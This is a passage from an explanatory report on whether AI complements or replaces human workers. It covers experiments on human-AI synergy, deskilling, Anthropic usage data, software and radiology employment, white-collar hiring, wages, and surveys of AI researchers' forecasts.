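The largest difference in the table depends on whether people or AI did better alone. Combining the two helped when people were better and hurt when AI was better. As AI improves, more tasks will move into the second group unless people get better at using AI.

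The figure for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although it is reliably higher than the figure for decision tasks. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI because it involves both ideas and routine production. For instance, an artist can decide what a picture should show and leave the details to the AI. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

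The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. When a person and an AI are almost equally good, luck partly determines which one scores higher in an experiment, so the higher score tends to overstate either one's ability. This can't explain a gap as large as 0.54, but it might account for some of the overall loss.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were not generative, so its results might not apply to language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update covering only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But a few errors are unlikely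 to explain the pattern, because it is so similar to the earlier one.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten provide no evidence about whether the person was needed. Medical research also often compares people working with AI to people working without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 reports, found that about 86% favoured working with AI. The review warns against reading this as an estimate of how well such collaboration works, since the reports measured very different things, including whether users liked the system.

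### Learning when to trust the machine

People in these experiments had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examines how the experiments in the 2024 review's 74 papers were set up. Participants typically came for one session, did about 30 cases without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback on the right answers.

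When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30. This makes sense, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see some results before they can tell good explanations from bad ones. But the 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback is also scarce in many jobs. A doctor, for example, may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

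Conversation may help more than one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%.

After adjusting for question difficulty, working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. Both combinations were more accurate than either the person or the model alone, which is synergy. Llama was less accurate than people were by themselves, so they can't just have been copying it. People even improved on questions the model couldn't answer by itself. With GPT-4o, they went from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on about 9%.

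Riedl and Weidmann also applied the method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This suggests that the gains in the first dataset came from the conversation rather than the statistical method.

However, a conversation also gives the model several attempts at a question. A fairer test of the person's contribution would let the model check and revise its answers when it works alone. Both models were also far behind the best systems of late 2026. A conversation could hardly improve the score of a model that already gets 99% of such questions right.

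People and AI can also divide the work, but only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average effect was positive but too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI divided the work, though researchers may have chosen this design for tasks that were easy to divide.

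### Consultants, researchers and doctors

Experiments with professionals show that the same tool can improve work on one task and worsen it on another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing up the market and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders who didn't know who had used AI rated their work about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for work done without it.

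The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet data made the wrong brand look best, and consultants could discover this only by carefully reading interviews with the company's staff. Without AI, 84% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those who used GPT-4 without training and 60% of those who were first trained to use it well. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the trained consultants spent less time on the problem, which suggests that the training made them trust GPT-4 more.

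Graders found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged them by how well they were argued would therefore have been less likely to catch the mistake.

The researchers deliberately chose a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment shows that AI can mislead experts but not how often it does. It compared consultants only with other consultants, so it is good evidence of augmentation on the shoe tasks but can't show whether the consultants improved on what GPT-4 would have written alone.

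Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, came closer to testing AI alone. They randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce the main results of a published social science paper from the original data, look for coding errors and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the "AI-led" teams, people had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

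| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with AI assistance did about as well as teams without it at reproducing results, but found fewer than half as many major errors, which matter most to a journal that wants to know whether a paper's conclusions hold. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Brodeur and his colleagues suggest that people may have made less effort once they could leave some of the responsibility to the AI.

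The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the AI-led teams were people relaying files to a chatbot, which is a poor substitute for an agent that can run the code itself. The 37% is therefore weak evidence about current systems. The drop in major errors detected may last longer, because it depends on how people behave when they have help, and a better AI could make them even less watchful.

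Doctors do not always make better diagnoses when they can use an AI that outperforms them. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2024, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, and a randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference material. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

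In the small 2026 study *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, doctors alone scored an average of 29.0 for the quality of their decisions, the AI alone 33.8, and doctors with AI 33.6. Doctors did much better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. The test used only five cases, so this is weak evidence.

People and AI did better together when they answered separately and their answers were then combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. Since the diagnoses were made separately, doctors could not overrule a right answer from the AI or defer to a wrong one. The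 study did not involve real patients.

### When good advice does harm

Amin and colleagues, whose model of double counting was described earlier, explain how useful information from an AI can make an expert perform worse. They split the effect of AI advice into the benefit of information the AI has and the person lacks, and the loss from using the advice badly. If the loss is larger than the benefit, the expert does better without the advice.

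They use this to define four outcomes: augmentation; complementarity, their word for synergy; impairment, where a person does worse with the AI than without it; and automation, where the AI does best alone.

In the model, the harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor may suspect a rare disease from a scan, then learn that an AI working mainly from the same scan agrees. The doctor may then become too confident and give too little weight to how rare the disease is.

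The result depends on how precise the AI's evidence is and how much it overlaps with the person's. The table shows which arrangement works best in the paper's main example, where the person's evidence has a precision of 1.

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | AI precision below 1.5 | above 1.5 |
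| 67% | AI precision below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 | above 1.1 |
| 85% | AI precision below 1 | never | above 1 |

If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm, and the range in which the two work best together shrinks until it disappears. Face matching may be a case of high overlap, because the person and the AI see the same two photographs. In the earlier experiments reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people working with AI were never more accurate than the AI alone.

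Every row of the table ends with the AI working alone. Amin and his colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Both conditions matter equally, because automation is better in the model only when people fail to allow for the overlap. Training could help them allow for it, as could an interface that separates what is new in the AI's advice from what the person has already seen. Developers could also train AI to predict what people tend to miss, even if this didn't improve its score when working alone.

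But a person can improve the result by too little to justify the cost of their time, as may happen if the AI's evidence is 50 times as precise as the doctor's. The model also doesn't estimate how much overlap there is in any actual job, and researchers have yet to measure it.

### What happened to chess teams

Chess is the best-documented case of people and machines passing through all these stages. Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 and the next year promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary ones.

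Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to investigate and which program to believe when the programs disagreed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this idea by comparing the same players' results in ordinary tournaments, tournaments for people with computers, and tournaments between chess programs. Skill at ordinary chess gave players no advantage once they were using a computer. Some players were consistently better than others at working with the programs, but this skill was unrelated to how well they played alone, or was even associated with playing worse.

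The advantage of having a person on the team did not last. Human-computer teams were still winning freestyle tournaments in 2014, but by 2017 a program playing alone could win one. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to consult their computers about each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so a person may have little left to add.

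Chess is unusually favourable to machines compared with other fields. Everything that matters is on the board, so a player has no information that the program lacks, and the rules define winning. Reading a scan without meeting the patient is fairly similar. Running a company is less like chess, because a manager can learn things from a conversation that are in no file, and may change the company's goals along the way. These differences give people a reason to stay involved in such work for longer than in chess, but not necessarily for ever, since a developer can also give an AI a camera, a telephone and access to the files.

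For well over a decade after a machine beat the world chess champion, human players could still help computers play better, which is more encouraging for people than the final result. This resembles the "fairly long interim" that Licklider expected. But chess programs improved gradually over those years, and such a period could be much shorter in fields where AI is improving faster.

### Who gains most

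In many experiments, the weakest performers gain the most from AI. Among the consultants working on the new shoe, both the more skilled and the less skilled half improved, but the less skilled half improved more. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in studies of programming and professional writing. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that AI shrank the gap between weaker and stronger participants by about 59%.

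A smaller gap between stronger and weaker performers can be a sign of substitution. If everyone copied the AI's answers, their own ability would no longer matter. They would all get the same score, and the weakest would have gained the most. Employers might then see little reason to pay more for stronger performers, or to hire people at all.

Stronger performers can gain more from AI than weaker ones when they have to judge its advice or turn it into something useful. Bigoni and her colleagues cite a study of people learning chess in which access to AI helped skilled players more than weak ones. According to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, small-business owners in Kenya who were already doing well benefited from an AI's advice, while those who were struggling tended to do worse when they followed it. A business owner has to know which of an AI's suggestions suit their shop,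 whereas a press release written by an AI may be ready to use.

Skill at working with AI is also partly separate from skill at the task. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did best alone were likely, but not certain, to do best with AI. At least 38% of the variation in how well people worked with AI could not be predicted from how well they worked alone. Riedl and Weidmann also scored people's messages for signs that they were thinking about what information the AI had or had misinterpreted. People who did this more got better answers from the AI but were no better at solving problems alone. These findings fit the chess results and suggest that firms hiring people to work with AI should test them both with and without it.

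### When the AI is withdrawn

People can do better work with AI without learning more. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave maths exercises to nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the exercises than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers did 127% better on the exercises than pupils without AI, and about as well on the exam.

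Bigoni and colleagues describe similar results from a programming course, where ChatGPT helped weaker students catch up mainly by reducing the mental effort required. They also cite an experiment that found less brain activity in areas linked to attention and memory when people wrote essays with ChatGPT. The essay result is weaker evidence of harm, because people would be expected to think less about an essay while ChatGPT is writing it, and the result doesn't show that they had become less able to write one themselves.

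Experienced professionals may lose skills too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish hospitals that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the hospitals introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. Spotting growths also relies more on perception than on reasoning.

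If the decline is real, it matters even where the AI is always available, because reviewers need their own skills to notice its mistakes. The reviewer who raised the total from 900 right answers to 920 corrected 40 errors but changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. If lack of practice halved the number of errors the reviewer caught, the total would fall back to 900. An employer who keeps people to check an AI may therefore have to regularly give them cases to solve without it, and accept that some of those cases will take longer and turn out worse.

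## Evidence from workplaces and labour markets

An experiment can show whether people work better with AI, but not whether their employer will then cut staff, take on more work or hire different people. AI companies' records show what people use the systems for, but not what happens to their jobs. Changes in jobs appear in national statistics, which rarely record who was using AI.

### Delegating a task and working on it together

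Since early 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index based on samples of conversations with its Claude models. A program sorts the conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) counts a conversation as automated if Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. The user might give a single instruction, such as to translate a document (a "directive" conversation), or ask Claude to edit an email and then just to make it more casual. It counts a conversation as augmented if the user develops the work together with Claude, asks for feedback or tries to learn something. "Augmented" describes how people used Claude, not whether they did better work than they would have alone.

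| Conversations on Claude.ai | Automated | Directive (part of automated) | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 52% |

Delegation rose quickly and then fell back. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) suggests that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation. PPC Land reports an augmented share of 53% for February 2026, almost the same as in November.

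Delegation is more common outside the chat website. Many businesses connect Claude directly to their own software, and the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's index classified 77% of this use as automated. People also delegate more in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programming. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post or article contains a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of exchange in the median chat that produces one.

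In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reports that automation fell sharply in business use, but the trend is hard to interpret. Claude Code accounted for a growing part of the sample, and it splits each job into many small requests, which the index labels as separate tasks. The measured share of automation could therefore fall even while people were delegating more.

Even a reliable measure of delegation would not measure job losses. Suppose ten analysts each spend two days of a five-day week drafting reports. If they delegate all the drafting to AI, the firm could do the same work with six analysts, or keep all ten and use the 20 days freed each week for other work. At a second firm, ten analysts do all their work with the AI and finish in half the time, so five could do the same work. The second firm's conversations would count as augmented, but it could cut more jobs than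 the first.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their usage. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing theirs. People who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job, but they may simply have been the most enthusiastic about AI. Also, about 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

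### Programmers write more code than they release

Software is the most advanced case, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Using data on when each developer used AI, they compared adopters with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

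The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not.

Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck between writing code and releasing it, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. In the simplest model that fits these figures, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 33%, compared with the 30% increase already achieved.

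But the gap between commits and releases could have causes other than a bottleneck. Agents may save their work more often than people do, and programmers may use them on small projects they never meant to release. The app figures may reflect the limited time people have to use apps.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence of a bottleneck, from inside one company. It followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. AI came to write about 90% of all pull requests. Their total number grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

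The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. As the company also turned to AI reviewers, the share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. These figures imply that about nine times as many changes went through without human review.

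The company hit the kind of bottleneck economists predict, but got around much of it. In economists' models, a weak link is usually a task that machines can't do, whereas here it was review, which the company had preferred people to do until the queue grew too long. An elasticity estimated while companies still insist on human review may therefore be too low once they stop. The steady reversal rate is reassuring, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for months. Developers under orders to double their output may also have split their work into smaller changes.

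Human attention is a similar bottleneck at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working under employees' direction put in six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in sessions with these agents come from agents waiting for a person. The bottleneck makes an hour of human attention more valuable, but it also gives the company a strong reason to build agents that need less of it.

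The bottleneck is much smaller when someone has already decided what the software should do. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work, backed by a team, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

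In a rewrite, the old program defines what the new one has to do, so nobody has to find out what customers want, and programmers can compare the two programs. These projects show that AI can replace years of programming, but programmers may not have lost years of paid work, because companies often put off rewrites that would take a team that long.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction

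When Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists, he expected AI to read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in late 2026. In the meantime, many hospitals besides the Mayo Clinic wanted more radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 radiology training places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by more than a third over the same decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%.

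One explanation is Charles Jones's point that radiologists do more than read scans. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and supervise scans. Demand for scans has also grown as populations have aged, and might grow further if AI makes scans cheaper to read.

Or the AI may not have been good enough to replace radiologists. Many of the tools look for a single problem, such as a stroke, and some perform worse at hospitals other than the ones that supplied their training data. If this is the main reason, radiologists' jobs are safe only until better systems arrive. Legal and insurance rules that require a doctor to sign the report could protect them for longer. Training places are also limited in the United States, which can keep pay high with or without AI.

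Rising pay and employment together are good evidence that demand for radiologists has not collapsed. But all of these explanations predict the same figures, so we can't tell from radiology which one will matter in other professions. Hinton misjudged both how fast the technology would improve and what hospitals would do with it.

### Missing jobs and fewer beginners

In the American economy, the clearest change is in hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.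 The report finds that employers were mostly hiring fewer white-collar workers rather than laying them off.

The fall of 700,000 is a count of jobs, but the other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the old trend had continued, which is an assumption. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports them. The Burning Glass Institute's February summary, *Rough time for office workers* (2026), says the main white-collar industries had been losing jobs since late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out and before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. AI may explain more of the later losses than of the early ones.

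The report's figures on entry-level jobs point more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, entry-level posts' share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed across the wider economy. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's partners, along with large employers such as UPS and General Motors.

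Company interviews also suggest that hiring falls before layoffs rise. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Because Anthropic interviewed its own customers, the companies are not typical, but they may show what later adopters will do.

Anthropic's own hiring has also shifted towards experienced staff. A Chinese account of its staff study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), reports that junior posts fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But the company had tripled in size in a year. If its technical hiring also tripled, it hired as many junior staff as before, so the lower share doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped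 hiring beginners.

Companies blame AI for only a small share of layoffs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count could be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales, or too low, because other companies prefer not to mention AI. It also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres has 319,000 more jobs than its trend predicts, though few of these would suit people laid off from work such as graphic design.

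The best-known study of young workers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used payroll records, which are more precise than surveys. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. The study compared workers within the same firms, so a general downturn at technology companies can't easily explain the result. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data, people mostly delegated tasks to AI. This suggests that delegation is related to job losses, although Anthropic's data don't measure those losses.

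However, a firm that hired too many people during the pandemic might also cut its beginners first. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) reviews newer research that links graduates' employment and earnings to what they studied. Hill concludes that this research strengthens the evidence that AI played a part, but that the correction in technology hiring remains another possible cause. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of chatbot use to official records for 11 exposed occupations and found no measurable effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The study period ended before AI agents could do much work alone.

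### Pay and the labour share

If AI were replacing workers, their pay might fall before their jobs disappeared. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations before and after 2023, separating those that use Claude heavily from the rest. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavy-use group and no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

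The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while the highest earners saw no significant change. This would be strange if AI were the cause, because people mostly use Claude for tasks from better-paid jobs. AI might be complementing high earners and replacing low earners. But low-paid workers had won unusually large pay rises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and the study may partly be measuring the end of those rises.

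Workers' share of all income has fallen too. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). The year was on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. This measure excludes self-employed earnings, so it is lower than the labour share of about 60% in the models for 2030.

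Workers' share of income had been slowly falling since about 2000, long before language models. Economists have blamed the growing power of large companies, trade with low-wage countries and earlier automation. The AI boom could also reduce the share without replacing anyone. If workers earn 51 of every 100 dollars of income, and chip makers then add 2 dollars of new profit, the workers' share falls to 50% even though they still earn 51 dollars.

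Even if AI caused labour's share of income to fall, that would not prove that machines and people are substitutes. If they are complements but chips are scarcer than people who can use them, the owners of the chips will take a larger share of income until the supply of chips catches up.

### What computers did to British workers

Computers have been changing office work long enough for researchers to compare whole careers. Bigoni and colleagues summarise a study by Andrea Ichino, Aldo Rustichini and Giulio Zanella of white people born in Britain between 1940 and 1984. The oldest of the three groups, born before 1955, had little contact with computers at work, and each younger group had more. Unlike most data on pay, the study's survey included tests of cognitive ability, so the researchers could separate the effects of ability from those of education.

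Graduates became more productive relative to people who left education after secondary school, as earlier research had found. But among people with the same education, the gap between those with high and low test scores narrowed, especially for graduates in non-routine and mental work. Lifetime earnings rose substantially for graduates with low scores and fell slightly for those with middle and high scores.

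Computers therefore seem to have complemented what people learned through education while partly replacing the ability that the tests measured. A spreadsheet does the arithmetic that once set a quick accountant apart, but the user still has to know which figures to enter. If this is right, computers both replaced and complemented human thinking, even for the same person.

Bigoni and colleagues warn that much else changed in Britain over those decades, that the study covers one country, and that AI may work differently. AI can also supply much of the knowledge that people used to get from education, so graduates can't count on the same advantage again.

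### The same figures under substitution and complementarity

Broadly, the two accounts predict different things about white-collar work.

| | If AI mainly replaced people | If AI mainly complemented people | American data for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar jobs | Fewer | More, if demand grows enough | 700,000 fewer than in April 2023 |
| Pay in jobs that use AI | Lower | Higher | Slower growth for low earners, no clear change for high earners |
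| Labour share | Lower | Stable or higher in the long run | Lower |
| Output per hour | Higher | Higher | Up 2.1% in a year |

Three of the four rows look more like substitution. But high interest rates and the end of the hiring boom would also reduce white-collar employment, and profits from the AI boom would also reduce the labour share. The last row is evidence against AI already explaining most of the change, because output per hour should then have grown unusually fast, whether AI was replacing people or helping them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the 2.1% growth at the low end of the range for the past two years.

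National averages can also hide cases where AI replaces some workers and complements others. If a firm uses AI in place of two junior analysts and hires one senior analyst to direct it, AI has replaced the juniors and complemented the senior, but the statistics show only a net loss of one job. Official job categories also change slowly, and Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that standard data can struggle to capture jobs that new technologies create. Missing those jobs would make the figures overstate substitution.

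Comparisons within firms avoid some of these problems, which is why the payroll study is more convincing than the count of missing jobs. A recovery in hiring would be a better test. If interest rates fell and firms resumed hiring except in junior jobs that people can delegate to AI, the pandemic and the cost of borrowing would no longer be plausible explanations.

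## Forecasts of when AI will outperform humans

Employment figures for 2026 are of little use for predicting 2030 or 2050, so anyone planning that far ahead relies on forecasts. Published forecasts of when AI will outperform humans range from the end of 2025 to 2116. Some of this range comes from disagreement about the technology, but a surprising amount arises because forecasters were predicting different things.

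### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers since 2016 when they expect AI to outperform humans. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in October 2025 but reports the results of the 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences, answered less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

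Respondents were randomly split into groups that answered one of two similar questions. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups had to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

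| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both of the later surveys, the average date moved one year earlier. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had also dated in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023. These trends are hard to reconcile, because HLMI would require machines to do every task, including these. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general impression of the field more than their view of any particular problem.

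The survey's combined forecast also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Each researcher supplied three pairs of dates and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The early part of the combined forecast can therefore reflect a minority who thought early HLMI was much more likely than the others did. For example, if a fifth of researchers gave HLMI by 2027 a 50% chance and the rest gave it none, the average would be 10%, although nobody had given that answer.

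### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The researchers put machines being able to do every task and machines being able to do every job 69 years apart, even though most jobs consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap was also more than 60 years in both earlier surveys. Chance differences between the groups can't explain a gap that large and persistent.

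Grace and colleagues don't know why the two forecasts differ, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents also had to estimate when the work of lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last. Someone who has just thought about the job hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been thinking about tasks in general.

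The gap may also reflect how people imagine machines replacing people. It is easy to picture a machine translating a contract, because that task has a clear beginning and end. A translator's job also includes noticing that the client has sent the wrong document, and it is easier to picture a person doing that with a machine's help. But noticing the wrong document is also a task, so the HLMI question already covers it.

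If machines have an independent 90% chance of mastering each of a job's 20 tasks by some date, they have only a 12% chance of mastering all 20 by then. This reasoning could justify a late date for full automation, but it would justify an equally late date for HLMI, which requires machines to master every task in every job. That makes the respondents' answers look even stranger. Those who gave early dates for HLMI were probably thinking of most tasks, or of the tasks they could easily list. If so, 2047 is a forecast of widespread substitution within jobs, and it is little evidence of when people will have nothing left to add.

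Another change of wording moved the dates by 17 years. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance by 2040. The others estimated the probability of HLMI by given years, and their answers implied a 50% chance by 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends including the answers about tasks and occupations in the pooled forecast and showing how widely individual researchers differ. This is more honest than quoting 2047 alone, though an average of two inconsistent answers is still hard to interpret. Definitions of HLMI also vary between surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes it as machines that can do most professions at least as well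 as a typical person, which is a much easier standard to meet than the one Grace's respondents were asked to forecast.

### Whether the sample was biased

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. The results could be biased if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. The team tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when machines would become smarter than people.

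People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They also expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

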